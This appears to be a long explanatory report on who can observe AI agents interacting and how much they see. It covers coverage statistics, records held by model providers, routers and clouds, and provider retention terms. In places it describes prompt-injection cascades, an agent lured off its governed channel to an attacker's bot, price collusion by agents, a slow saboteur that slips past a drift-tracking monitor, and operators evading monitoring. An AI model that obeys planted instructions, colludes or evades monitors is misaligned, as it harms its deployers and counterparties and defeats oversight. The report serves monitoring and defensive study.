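# Who can observe AI agents interacting: model providers, cloud hosts, protocol operators, payment networks and platforms

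## What it means to observe a population of interacting agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out (a web search, a purchase, a message to another company), and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that runs it and on whose behalf it acts. Some authors call this party the "operator" or "principal", and others reserve "deployer" for a company that serves agents to customers. Observing a population of agents means recording, from some position on the paths that connect them, which agents are active, which ones interact, and perhaps what their messages contain.

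Such dealings are still new. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) interviewed marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute. The organisations said they had plenty of agents but seldom connected them on purpose. Agents more often met by accident, through a calendar, document or codebase that several of them used. Contact between strangers' agents is starting with consumers, who send personal agents such as the open-source OpenClaw to deal with companies' customer-service systems. Since January 2026, some Australian bank customers have also been able to authorise an agent to pay with their card. There may be more contact than the report found, because the interviews covered only a selection of firms and the analysis leaves out dealings between two consumers' agents.

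### Interactions and the communication graph

An interaction is the set of messages, calls or payments by which two agents complete one exchange. A request for a quote, the haggling after it and the final payment all belong to one interaction, however many messages it takes. Each message has content, which is what it says, and metadata: who sent it to whom, when, and at what length. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, a preprint on the protocols agents use to talk to each other, writes the metadata of a message *m* as

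obs(*m*) = (src, dst, *t*, ℓ, *d*)

where src and dst identify the sending and receiving ends, *t* is the time, ℓ the length and *d* the direction. Encrypting the content does not remove these values, because a network cannot deliver a message without an address.

Descriptors collected over weeks form a communication graph, a record of which agent contacted which, when, how often and with how much data. Each contact is an edge, and the nodes in Dangol's definition are the identifiers that agents show to the network. A deployer can run one agent under several addresses, or several agents behind one address, so building a graph of agents or deployers also requires matching identifiers to their owners.

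Even a communication graph that included every message would leave out some of the influence agents have on each other. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file that both read and write. By this definition, two pricing agents that watch each other's public prices are linked, but if they never exchange a message, the communication graph has no edge between them.

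### Why anyone wants the whole population

The usual reason to observe a population of agents is that some failures leave only unremarkable traces in the record of any single agent. In a cascade, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web post, and an agent that reads the post obeys them and passes them on to other agents in its messages. Reid and colleagues cite Riegler and Gautam's count of 506 attempts to plant such instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The count covers only attempts, and the spread from company to company is a scenario that Reid and colleagues construct. In that scenario, each company would find in its logs an unexpected API call (a request from one program to another), or an account that its agent followed for no clear reason, and would not recognize a cascade from that alone.

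Collusion can be harder to spot because it need not involve any message. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36%, according to a study by Assad and colleagues that the Gradient Institute cites. The algorithms had no way to communicate with each other, and each seller's own log would show a firm responding sensibly to its rivals. These algorithms were not language models; the evidence that language-model agents collude on prices comes from simulations. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes searching a market's transaction network for circular payments and for price-fixing among supposedly independent agents, which requires comparing the records of many agents.

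Agents can fail in correlated ways without any contact with each other. Suppose one insurer cuts its price slightly and a large population of shopping agents switches to it on the same day. The insurer raises its price in response, and the agents all leave together for another insurer. Each customer's record shows one ordinary change of insurer. Reid and colleagues compare the pattern to the stock-market crash of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a brief loss of about $1 trillion in share value.

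*TrinityGuard* lists six risks, including cascading failure, that appear only at the level of the whole system, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascades. Even if such tests cannot predict these harms, one agent's record can sometimes reveal them. In the Gradient Institute's example of price collusion, the deployers could detect it by reading an agent's written reasoning, where the agent works out that undercutting is unprofitable. Observing the population matters most when nobody has access to the agents' reasoning, or when each agent's reasoning is innocent but their combined actions cause harm. Reid and colleagues describe a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which an organisation can fully observe its own agents without seeing the wider pattern they are part of.

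### Visibility and its three measures

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides much of the vocabulary for this problem. It defines visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" people use AI agents, and examines three kinds of measures that would increase it.

An **agent identifier** tells other parties whether an AI agent is behind an output, and possibly which one. On a request to a website it could be a short header; on an image, a watermark. Whoever designs the scheme has to settle which outputs carry the identifier, who can read it, and whether it points to one particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. It can also carry further facts, such as test results for the underlying model, the tools the agent can reach and the name of its user. Chan and colleagues call this bundle an agent card. (A2A, a widely known protocol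 for messages between agents, uses the same name for something narrower, a public file in which an agent advertises its skills and its address.)

In **real-time monitoring**, software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks anything that breaks a rule. It suits clear rules, such as spending caps and bans on using certain tools or leaking sensitive data. Chan and colleagues also suggest monitoring several agents jointly to look for possible signs of collusion, such as correlated price movements.

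**Activity logs** record some of an agent's inputs and outputs. Investigators use them after an incident, and they can also help trace harms that build up slowly. Tracing such harms may require keeping the logs long after the agent stops running.

Chan and colleagues focus on agents that a company provides to its customers, because the agents' inputs and outputs already pass through that company's systems. For agents that people run themselves, they look to the firms that rent out computing power and to the websites and tools the agents need, which could refuse agents without identifiers. They do not recommend adopting the measures immediately. If an agent does much of someone's business, a record of its activity reveals much of what that person does.

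### Seeing, recording, analysing, intervening

The three measures combine abilities that often belong to different parties. A vantage point is a position in the path of an interaction from which a party can record some part of it. Dangol distinguishes four: the network links, an intermediary that forwards messages, a registry (a directory in which agents look one another up), and the endpoints. A party that holds a vantage point is an observer, whether or not it looks, and its coverage is the share of agents or interactions it can record.

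An organization's position determines what it can observe, but it still chooses what to record. A company that runs an agent for a customer can access every input, because its own machines process them, yet it may choose to keep none. Chan and colleagues compare this to a chat service whose filter deletes harmful messages immediately without saving anyone's conversation. When they wrote, some cloud providers already sold businesses access to language models with no logging, while still running automated checks for abuse. Google's no-logging provision, however, kept logs for 72 hours.

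Records are of little use until somebody analyses them, and analysis depends on knowing what to look for. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the attacking agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in an evaluation it was running. It became clear that this evaluation had produced the attack only when the two investigations connected. Each company held records, but neither set was enough to show whose agent it was. Attribution, which means tracing an action to the account or deployer responsible for it, is a separate problem from stopping an attack, and Hugging Face stopped this one before anyone had attributed it.

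Intervening requires control over something the agent needs. Chan and colleagues concede that people harmed by agents could understand what is happening and still be unable to stop it. Tomašev and colleagues separate observation from intervention in their design for a market of agents. Monitoring software tracks signs of trouble, such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents, and separate "circuit breakers" respond, first by raising the cost of transactions or limiting their rate, and in extreme cases by pausing all non-essential activity. Only whoever runs the market can use these circuit breakers, so a researcher with a perfect copy of the communication graph could not pause anything. A company that rents out servers, however, can switch one off without reading any of the data on it.

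### Three tiers of governance

The rules two agents share determine who can require that records be kept and that different parties combine them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation runs every agent and can log the whole system. An example is a company whose help-desk agents sort and answer its own staff's IT requests. Under **federated governance**, several organisations bring their agents into a shared setting, such as a marketplace, and accept common rules. Each organisation still governs its own agents and by default keeps its logs to itself, but the shared rules can require members to report incidents or pool their monitoring data. **Open environments** have no common authority. Agents meet unknown counterparties on public infrastructure, with no one to vouch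 for them, and any shared standard is voluntary. No one has the authority to make every agent carry an identifier, so an identity scheme will always miss some of the population.

A deployer picks its tier by choosing where its agents operate, but an agent can end up outside that tier. Reid and colleagues describe "substrate escape", in which a counterparty induces an agent to follow a link or move the conversation to a channel outside the governed setting. The security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated a version of this by using hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent accept messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. An observer who can see only the governed channel would miss the rest of such a conversation.

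### One exchange and the parties along its path

An invented purchase can illustrate how most of the relevant parties are involved. A furniture workshop asks agent A to buy hinges. A uses an API to reach a closed model, one whose maker does not release the parameters. The rest of A runs on a machine that the workshop rents from a cloud company. A searches a registry and finds agent B, which sells for a hardware supplier. B runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, on the supplier's own server. B is a self-hosted agent because its deployer controls the machine that runs both the model and the software. Traffic to the server passes through a content delivery network, a company that carries and filters traffic for other parties' sites. A and B exchange twelve messages about sizes, price and delivery. A pays by card, then files the order on an online marketplace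 where the workshop has an account.

The twelve messages produce twelve descriptors of the kind Dangol defines and a single edge in the communication graph. The exchange as a whole crosses these layers:

| Step | Layer | Party at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| A works out what to do next | Closed model behind an API | Model provider |
| A's software runs and stores its files | Rented machine | Cloud host |
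| A looks for a supplier | Registry | Registry operator |
| Messages travel between A and B | Internet links | Network carriers |
| Messages arrive at B's side | Content delivery network | Network intermediary |
| B reads, decides and replies | Supplier's own server, with an open-weight model | B's deployer |
| A pays | Card system | Card issuer (the workshop's bank), card network, acquirer (the supplier's bank) |
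| A files the order | Marketplace | Platform operator |

The table has no row for the protocol because A2A, which the Linux Foundation hosts, is a published standard and does not put anyone in the path of a message. The protocol adds an observer only when someone operates infrastructure for it. In this example that infrastructure is the registry, though other deployers also route their agents' traffic through a gateway.

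A and B share no framework, so their exchange belongs to the open tier by the Gradient Institute's test, even though the card payment and the marketplace order each have their own rules. The workshop depends on outside companies for nearly every step A takes, while the supplier runs B mostly on its own, with help from a content delivery network and a bank. One company can appear in more than one row, since the firm that provides A's model may also own the cloud A runs on. If the workshop ran both the model and the rest of A on its own machines and already knew B's address, the model provider, the cloud host and the registry operator would all drop off the list.

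## How to measure what an observer covers

An observer that can record 40% of all agents could see 3% of interactions or 89%. Each interaction involves two agents, and the observer may be able to record both, one or neither. The share it sees depends on what counts as seeing an interaction, how busy the recorded agents are and which agents they deal with.

### One end or both

Let *s* be the share of agents the observer can record. Assume for now that all agents are equally active and pick their counterparties at random. Each end of an interaction then belongs to a recorded agent with probability *s*, independently of the other end, which gives:

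- both ends: *s*²
- exactly one end: 2*s*(1 − *s*)
- neither end: (1 − *s*)²

Both-end coverage is therefore *s*². One-end coverage, the share of interactions with at least one recorded party, is 1 − (1 − *s*)². If *s* = 0.4, both-end coverage is 16% and one-end coverage is 64%, so the observer has no record of the other 36% of interactions.

Which of the two matters depends on what the observer wants to find out. In the hinge purchase, someone with full access to agent A could read all twelve messages and learn what the two agents agreed, without any access to B. They couldn't learn how B arrived at its price, or what B offered other customers that morning. Someone who suspects that two sellers' agents are fixing prices would want to see the reasoning of both.

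Coverage falls quickly for anything longer than a single exchange. If an instruction passes along a chain of five agents, an observer that covers 40% of agents has a 0.4⁵, or about 1%, chance of recording all five. If recording the agent at either end of a link is enough, the chance of seeing every link rises to 26%. For three agents passing money in a ring, a pattern that Tomašev and colleagues want to search for, the chance is 6% for recording all three agents and 35% for seeing every link.

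The square law applies to the contact-tracing apps used during the Covid-19 pandemic. Such an app can trace a contact only if both people carry it, so if 20% of a population installs the app and people mix at random, it covers 4% of contacts. This follows from the contact rates used to model an epidemic in *The impact of homophily on digital proximity tracing* (Burgio, Steinegger and colleagues, 2021), though the paper is mainly about what happens when people do not mix at random.

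### Agents that deal with their own kind

Burgio and colleagues cite figures from Switzerland showing that about 70% of app users' contacts also used the app, when only 20% of the country did. The app therefore covered about 14% of all contacts, rather than the 4% expected if people mixed at random. Agents could cluster in the same way, for example if a marketplace steers its members' agents towards each other.

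To add this to the formulas, suppose that with probability *r* an agent deals with its own kind (recorded or unrecorded) and otherwise picks a counterparty at random from the whole population. Then *r* is the correlation between whether one agent in an interaction is recorded and whether the other is. A recorded agent's counterparty is also recorded with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*s*, and multiplying by *s* gives the first line below. The same reasoning for unrecorded agents gives the second.

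- both ends: *s*² + *r*·*s*(1 − *s*)
- neither end: (1 − *s*)² + *r*·*s*(1 − *s*)

The Swiss figures correspond to an *r* of about 0.63. For an observer with 40% of agents, the results look like this:

| *r* | Both ends | Exactly one end | Neither end | At least one end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4% | 72% | 24% | 76% |
| 0 | 16% | 48% | 36% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 24% | 48% | 52% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

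Clustering raises both-end coverage and lowers one-end coverage, so it helps only if the observer needs to see both ends. A negative *r* means that agents the observer can record tend to interact with agents it can't. This might happen if an observer could record shoppers' agents but not the agents of the shops they buy from.

Epidemic models show a similar trade-off. Rizi, Faqeeh and colleagues (2021), in *Epidemic Spreading and Digital Contact Tracing*, found that some clustering of contact-tracing app users made outbreaks smaller, but too much was harmful because the disease then spread freely among everyone else. Any preference for contact between users and non-users made outbreaks larger. They also found that the share of people with the app generally mattered more than how reliably an alert led to quarantine. A chain of malicious instructions may not spread like a virus, but the result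 is at least a reason to ask about an observer's reach before how well it responds.

The formulas still apply only when all agents are equally active. Rizi and colleagues avoid the equivalent restriction by counting the ends of contacts that belong to app users, rather than the users themselves. The correction can be large. If the recorded 40% of agents are three times as active as the rest, they account for two thirds of all interaction ends, and with random mixing the observer has both ends of 44% of interactions and at least one end of 89%. If they are a third as active, the figures drop to 3% and 33%. The share of agents an observer sees is therefore hard to interpret without knowing their share of activity.

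The worst case for an observer is a group of agents outside its reach that deal mostly with each other. Under random mixing, an unrecorded agent still tends to appear in the observer's records as the counterparty of a recorded one. If it deals with five agents, the chance that all five are also unrecorded is 0.6⁵, or 8%. That chance rises to 33% with *r* = 0.5 and to 100% with *r* = 1. At *r* = 1, the observer could easily conclude that it was seeing everything, because the 60% of agents it missed would trade only among themselves and every counterparty in its records would be an agent it already knew.

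For the same reason, an observer cannot work out its coverage from its own records. It can count the interactions in which it records one or both agents, but to turn those counts into percentages it also needs the number in which it records neither. It can get that number from the formulas only by assuming that unrecorded agents interact as often as recorded ones.

### What missing agents do to the picture

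Gaps in coverage also distort the shape of the network an observer records. In *Effects of missing data in social networks*, Kossinets randomly deleted parts of a network of 16,726 physicists, linked by co-authorship, and measured how much the results changed. The error in the average number of co-authors per physicist reached 10% when about 10% of the physicists were missing. The error in the size of the largest connected group, in which every physicist is linked to every other by some path of co-authorships, reached 10% when about 8% were missing.

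The average was much less distorted when physicists stayed in the network but failed to answer a hypothetical survey about their co-authors. Up to 30% could fail to respond before the average was off by more than 10%. As with one-end coverage, a link disappears only if neither person reports it, so 30% non-response loses roughly 0.3², or 9%, of the links. Gaps in coverage affect an observer that can use records from one end in the same way that non-response affects Kossinets's survey. If the observer needs records from both ends, the effect is like removing physicists from the network altogether.

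Stumpf and Wiuf, in *Sampling properties of random graphs*, worked out the both-ends case mathematically. If an observer includes each node with probability *p* and sees an edge only when it has included both nodes, the average number of contacts per node falls to *p* times its true value. Once this number drops below one in a classical random graph, the large connected part breaks into small fragments. For example, if agents have an average of two random contacts each, about 80% of them belong to one connected network. An observer that includes 40% of the agents would see an average of 0.8 contacts per agent, and so would see only fragments. If a cascade ran through most of this population, the observer would see scattered incidents with no apparent connection.

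Hubs also appear to have fewer connections when an observer sees only part of a network. *The effects of incomplete protein interaction data on structural and evolutionary inferences* gives an example from biology, in which a protein with 283 partners appears to have about 113 when the sample contains 40% of proteins, and about 57 at 20%. An agent that brokers deals for hundreds of others would appear to lose contacts in the same proportion.

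*Subnets of scale-free networks are not scale-free* (Stumpf, Wiuf and May, 2005) showed that an observer can extrapolate from a sample to the full network only if the number of contacts per node follows the same family of distributions in both. Classical random graphs meet this condition, but scale-free networks, in which most nodes have few contacts and a few have very many, do not, because a sample of one contains too many nodes with a single contact.

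Two later papers disagree, at least for biological networks. *Deducing topology of protein-protein interaction networks from experimentally measured sub-networks* reports that samples of scale-free protein networks closely resemble the original. *Topological and statistical analyses of gene regulatory networks* finds that samples of edges, rather than nodes, stay scale-free. Some of this dispute is about definitions, since Stumpf and Wiuf accept that the pattern survives among the best-connected nodes. The difference between sampling nodes and sampling edges is substantive, though, and it applies to agents. A company that hosts some of the agents samples nodes, while a company that carries some of the traffic between agents samples edges and is more likely to see busy agents, because they have more edges. The bias varies with the sampling method, as *Statistical properties of sampled networks*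 (2005) also found, so a correction that suits one observer may be wrong for another.

Agents can also interact through several channels, and an observer may be missing one of them entirely. In Kossinets's network the equivalent of a channel is a paper, which links all its authors at once. Missing papers led to overestimates of clustering, the chance that two co-authors of the same physicist had also written with each other, while missing responses from physicists led to underestimates. The two errors can partly cancel, so an analyst who fixes only one of them may end up with a worse estimate. Sharma, Magnani and Montesi (2014) argue in *Missing data in multiplex networks* that missing data does even more damage when the same actors interact over several networks, as two agents do when they negotiate over one system and pay over another.

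Some of the errors caused by incomplete data can be corrected. *Estimation of Global Network Statistics from Incomplete Data* (Bliss, Danforth and Dodds, 2014) uses the fact that a random sample containing a share *q* of the nodes contains about *q*² of the edges. Dividing the observed number of edges by *q*² therefore estimates the true number, and dividing the observed average number of contacts by *q* estimates the true average. In their tests, the second estimate was within 5% of the true value in all but the smallest samples. They then used related methods for sampled messages to estimate the full network of Twitter replies in late 2008, which was possible because they knew roughly what share of all tweets they had received, between 25% and 55%. Bliss and colleagues call knowledge of the missing share a critical assumption, and no census of agents exists to supply it.

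### Estimating the agents nobody recorded

Two observers whose records overlap can try to estimate their coverage themselves with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. The ecologist marks one catch, releases it, and checks how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Say that observer X has recorded 600 agents, observer Y has recorded 500, and 200 agents appear in both sets. X has recorded 200 of Y's 500 agents, or 40%. If X is as likely to record one of Y's agents as any other agent, then X has recorded 40% of the whole population, and the population is 600 ÷ 0.4 = 1,500. In general,

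estimated population = (agents seen by X × agents seen by Y) ÷ agents seen by both

Together the two have recorded 900 different agents, so the estimate implies that another 600 exist that neither has recorded.

If there are also 500 agents that neither observer could ever record, the estimate is still 1,500, because X's 600 agents, Y's 500 and the 200 they share haven't changed. But the true population is now 2,000, so X's coverage is 30% rather than 40%. The estimate would be the same however many such agents there were. Capture–recapture only accounts for missed agents that both observers had a chance of recording, so it leaves out any that neither could reach, including the sealed-off groups that were the worst case above.

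The estimate also goes wrong if the two observers' chances of recording an agent are related. If both mostly record the agents of large companies, they will have more agents in common than chance would produce. With 300 in common instead of 200, the estimate falls to 1,000. Rival suppliers, such as two competing model providers, tend to have too few agents in common, because a deployer that uses one has less reason to use the other. With 50 in common, the estimate rises to 6,000. A model provider and a payment network might be a better pair, as long as an agent's choice of model has little to do with how it pays. With a third observer, an analyst can test for some of these dependencies, but the estimate still leaves out agents that none of the three can record.

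This assumes that the observers can tell when they have recorded the same agent. If X and Y fail to match half of the 200 agents they share, they will count 100 in common and estimate a population of 3,000. Missed matches make the unseen population look larger and unreachable agents make it look smaller, so both errors could be large and the total could still look plausible.

### Depth, identity, delay and retention

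Two observers with the same coverage can differ greatly in what they learn and what they can do about it. Describing an observer properly requires answering five separate questions.

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Coverage | What share of agents can the observer record, and what share of interactions at one end and at both? |
| Depth | Does it get the content of messages or only the metadata? |
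| Identity | Does a record lead to a temporary address, an account, or a person or company? |
| Delay | How soon after an event can somebody use the record? |
| Retention | How long does the record last? |

**Depth** is a matter of degree, because metadata can reveal a good deal about content. Dangol ran 270 workflows of nine kinds on real agents that communicated over A2A, and trained a classifier on metadata alone. It identified the kind of task 67% of the time, against 11% for guessing. The classifier relied on recognising workflows it had seen before, and its accuracy fell to 18% on combinations of agents that were absent from its training data. An observer who has watched a deployer's routine for months may therefore be able to tell from metadata what its agents are doing today, but would learn little about the task if the agents did something new. Dangol put the workflows together for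 the experiment, so ordinary traffic could be easier or harder to classify.

Deployers can reduce this depth by disguising their metadata, but they depend on others doing the same. In a separate test, Dangol had a growing share of the serving agents' operators pad their messages, make the timing more even and change identifiers. The classifier's accuracy did not fall when a quarter of them did so. It was 91% when half did, 79% when three quarters did and about 38% when all did.

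**Identity** affects the other four measures, since an observer that cannot tell agents apart cannot count them. One agent can use several addresses and several agents can share one, so a count of addresses may be too high or too low. Kossinets notes the same difficulty in police work, where suspects' false or multiple identities distort the network that investigators draw. A record that leads to an account is more useful than one that leads to an address, but the account may belong to a reseller or to a company that runs agents for thousands of customers. An observer reporting its coverage should therefore say whether it is counting addresses, accounts, agents or deployers.

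**Delay** determines whether an observer can still change the outcome. In Dangol's main experiment, the classifier was right 37% of the time after seeing the first three tenths of a workflow, and reached its full 67% after four tenths. An observer who analyses traffic as it passes could therefore often know what an agent is doing with more than half of the task left. If the same metadata arrived in a monthly file, the observer could use it to investigate, but any payment would have gone through long before.

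**Retention** sets how far back an investigator can look. When a case needs records from two observers, the shorter retention period is usually the limit. Retention matters most for slow changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulation of five agents that questioned one another and learned from the answers, while a monitor compared the group's state with its previous 200 steps. The monitor raised an alarm when one agent, a saboteur, switched to bad answers over 10 steps. When the switch took 800 steps, the monitor's baseline shifted along with it, and the group's state stayed mostly within the limits.

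Helm and colleagues tried a fixed baseline, always comparing agents' behaviour with the earliest records. In a group without a saboteur, this produced repeated false alarms because the agents' behaviour also drifted as they learned. This happened even though the monitor had complete coverage and could question every agent in the group. They conjecture that every monitor faces this choice between flagging honest learning and missing a patient attacker. An investigator could use older records to establish that the agents had changed, but not whether the cause was learning or sabotage.

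## What model providers can see

A model provider runs the language model that an agent calls at every step. Each call arrives as text, so the provider receives a record of what the agent has read, what it intends to do and what its tools have returned. Contracts and the route each call takes determine which company holds that record and for how long.

### One model call

Suppose that in the hinge purchase the supplier's agent, B, has just quoted a price. Agent A's software sends a request to A's model provider. The request normally contains the workshop's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools A may use, the conversation so far and B's quote. The model returns text that may include some reasoning, followed by either a reply for B or a tool request. A tool request is a structured instruction such as "pay this invoice". A's software carries it out and includes the result in the next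 request to the provider.

Chocron and colleagues represent the provider's log of a call as five items: the input, the output, the time, a session identifier and the account that made the call. The input includes B's words, because A's software has to send them to the model to get a response. A's provider can therefore read them, even though the supplier has no contract with that provider and may not know which company it is. Most agents resend the earlier conversation with every call, because the model keeps no memory between calls. A provider that stored only A's last call could therefore hold nearly the whole negotiation.

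The provider sees the API calls, but not the agent's tools running or their effects in the world. If the model requests a payment, the provider sees the request and, in the next call, whatever the payment tool reported, whether or not the report is true. The provider also doesn't see any processing done before the call. A's software could summarise B's message, translate it or remove the names, and the provider would receive only the edited version. Chocron and colleagues expect malicious operators to rewrite incoming text this way to remove any traceable marker planted in it. An ordinary developer might do the same to keep requests short, since providers charge by length.

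Some tools run on the provider's side. The more of an agent's system a customer has the provider run, the more the provider can see. *API and data retention*, Anthropic's terms for its Claude models, distinguishes these tools from those that run in the customer's environment, such as the one that lets an agent type commands on a computer. Anthropic fetches web pages for agents and runs code for them in containers, whose data it can keep for up to 30 days. It also sells Managed Agents, a service that keeps the transcript of each session until the customer deletes it.

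### From calls to agents

A log of calls does not show how many agents made them. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider can tie each call to a session. However, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to do this for customers who build their own agents on its API. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, because it also wrote the software that makes the calls. For other agents, overlapping conversation histories might help match one call with the next, but the overlap disappears when an agent trims or summarises its history.

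The account is a more reliable identifier, but one account can cover hundreds of agents or all of a reseller's customers. Agents can also start other agents, for example by calling copies of themselves through an API. When Chan and colleagues described this in 2024, there was no way to determine that one agent had created another. Deployers can also split one operation across several accounts, which both Anthropic and OpenAI associate with serious misuse.

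### What the provider keeps

In November 2026 the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their APIs included these:

| Arrangement | Prompts and outputs that the provider keeps |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | None in those logs, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
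| Anthropic, "Covered Models" such as Claude Fable 5.2 | Everything for at least 30 days |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | Nothing after the response, except what the law requires and flagged content, which it may keep for up to two years |

Anthropic's terms for its other models are less clear. *API and data retention* says the company does not retain conversation content by default, whereas *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* gives 30 days as the standard setting. The second document also says a customer with zero retention can turn on storage for a single workspace, a subdivision of its account, but only for later requests. An investigator could therefore find a month of records for one of a company's projects and none for another.

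Model providers keep some data even under zero retention. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that check traffic for signs of abuse, so it may know that an account set off a warning without having the text that caused it. Zero retention also doesn't cover some features. For instance, if an OpenAI customer with zero retention uses the company's stored conversations or hosted agents, data stays on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes it.

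The larger drawback of zero retention is that the provider cannot compare today's calls with last week's. Anthropic's *Covered Models* justifies the 30-day rule on the ground that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. OpenAI described the same weakness in its own systems in August 2026. According to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), safety checks for zero-retention customers had until then assessed each interaction separately, although some harmful intentions become clear only when several are viewed together.

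Many customers, especially in regulated industries, could not accept a provider holding their data for a month. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with systems in which software, not the provider's staff, examines stored traffic. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing gives the company the category and severity of an alert and gives the customer the full details. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of those logs, and the customer's staff review any warnings.

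Anthropic is introducing its system in phases. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal business applications with zero retention. Anthropic checks these customers' live traffic but doesn't have a month of stored text to search. They may include some of the largest companies that use agents.

### Resale, routers and mixed models

A company can develop a model without receiving the calls that agents make to it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the model's developer delivers its software, and AWS copies it into accounts that only the Bedrock team controls. The developer has no access to customers' prompts, the model's answers or the logs.

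In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became an exception. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who wanted to use the model on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them. Under the current terms, described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS instead stores all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic itself for up to 30 days, except for customers with temporary zero retention. AWS staff carry out any human review, and AWS does not share the stored traffic with Anthropic. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag.

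Whoever runs the model and handles the calls has the provider's view of an agent's activity. With Bedrock that is AWS, but AWS also offers a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic processes the data itself. Knowing that an agent uses Claude through Amazon is therefore not enough to tell who holds its records. Google Cloud similarly sells one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages.

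Routers add another company to the path. They accept an agent's call and forward it to whichever provider is cheapest or available. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) points out that a router can access the prompts and tool data that pass through it, and that a provider's promise to delete prompts does not cover the router's own logs. OpenRouter, one such service, says that storing prompts and responses is optional, but it keeps metadata about each request.

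Some routers also tamper with the traffic. Liu and colleagues, cited by Kochar and colleagues, tested 428 routers, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Nine injected malicious code, and 17 accessed the researchers' cloud credentials. If a router changes a model's answer, the provider's log no longer matches what the agent received. An investigator who relied on the log could wrongly blame the model or the deployer for the change.

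An agent that switches between providers leaves part of its record with each, though the provider that takes the last call may receive the whole conversation. If A began its negotiation on one company's model and finished on another's, the first company would have the opening offers and the second might have everything. If agents divided tasks between models and passed along only short summaries, neither company would have the full record. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who broke into several Mexican government bodies using both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

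### What providers have learned so far

In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a method for studying its traffic. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see the groups without reading the conversations. Anthropic reported that Clio had found a network of automated accounts that wrote spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the accounts could be identified by their similar prompts.

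Its 2026 study of agent autonomy applied a similar approach to a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API. Claude read each call along with the instructions and conversation that preceded it, then scored the call's risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10. Software grouped similar calls, and the researchers compared the groups' average scores.

Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. It found some human involvement in 73%, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers' checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none.

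The provider's limited view also affects the study's findings. One group of agents appeared to trade cryptocurrency on their own, with an average autonomy of 7.7 and a risk of 2.2, but Anthropic could not tell whether any trade went through. Many of the apparent data thefts were probably security tests. An agent that seemed to act alone might have had a person checking its work later, outside the API. Because the researchers sampled calls rather than agents, an agent that edits files hundreds of times has far more weight in the results than one that makes a single payment.

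When Anthropic could link calls into sessions, it could study behaviour over time, such as how long Claude Code worked before stopping or being interrupted by a user. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

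None of this work measured contact between agents. The autonomy study comes closest, because its definition of an agent includes tools for "sending messages to other agents". Some of the 998,481 calls may well have been such messages, but Anthropic did not publish a count. A model provider would find them hard to count, because a request to send an email rarely shows whether a person or an agent will read it. The Claude Code studies are about an agent and its user, and Clio's spam network was a set of accounts with a common purpose rather than agents interacting with one another.

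Investigators of attacks also tend to look for a common operator. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. To uncover a campaign like that, a provider has to connect sessions that serve the same people. But when strangers' agents affect one another, their accounts have different owners, payment details and purposes, so the account details give the provider no reason to compare them.

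### Two agents that collude through prices

Price collusion tests what a provider could do about that problem. Suppose two rival suppliers each run a pricing agent on the same provider's model. Every morning each agent looks up the other's public price for a hinge, reviews its own sales and sets a price for the day. Over three months both prices climb from $4 to $5 and stay there. The agents never message each other, and neither mentions avoiding a price war in its reasoning. Anyone who read one session would see an agent check a competitor's price and set its own close to it.

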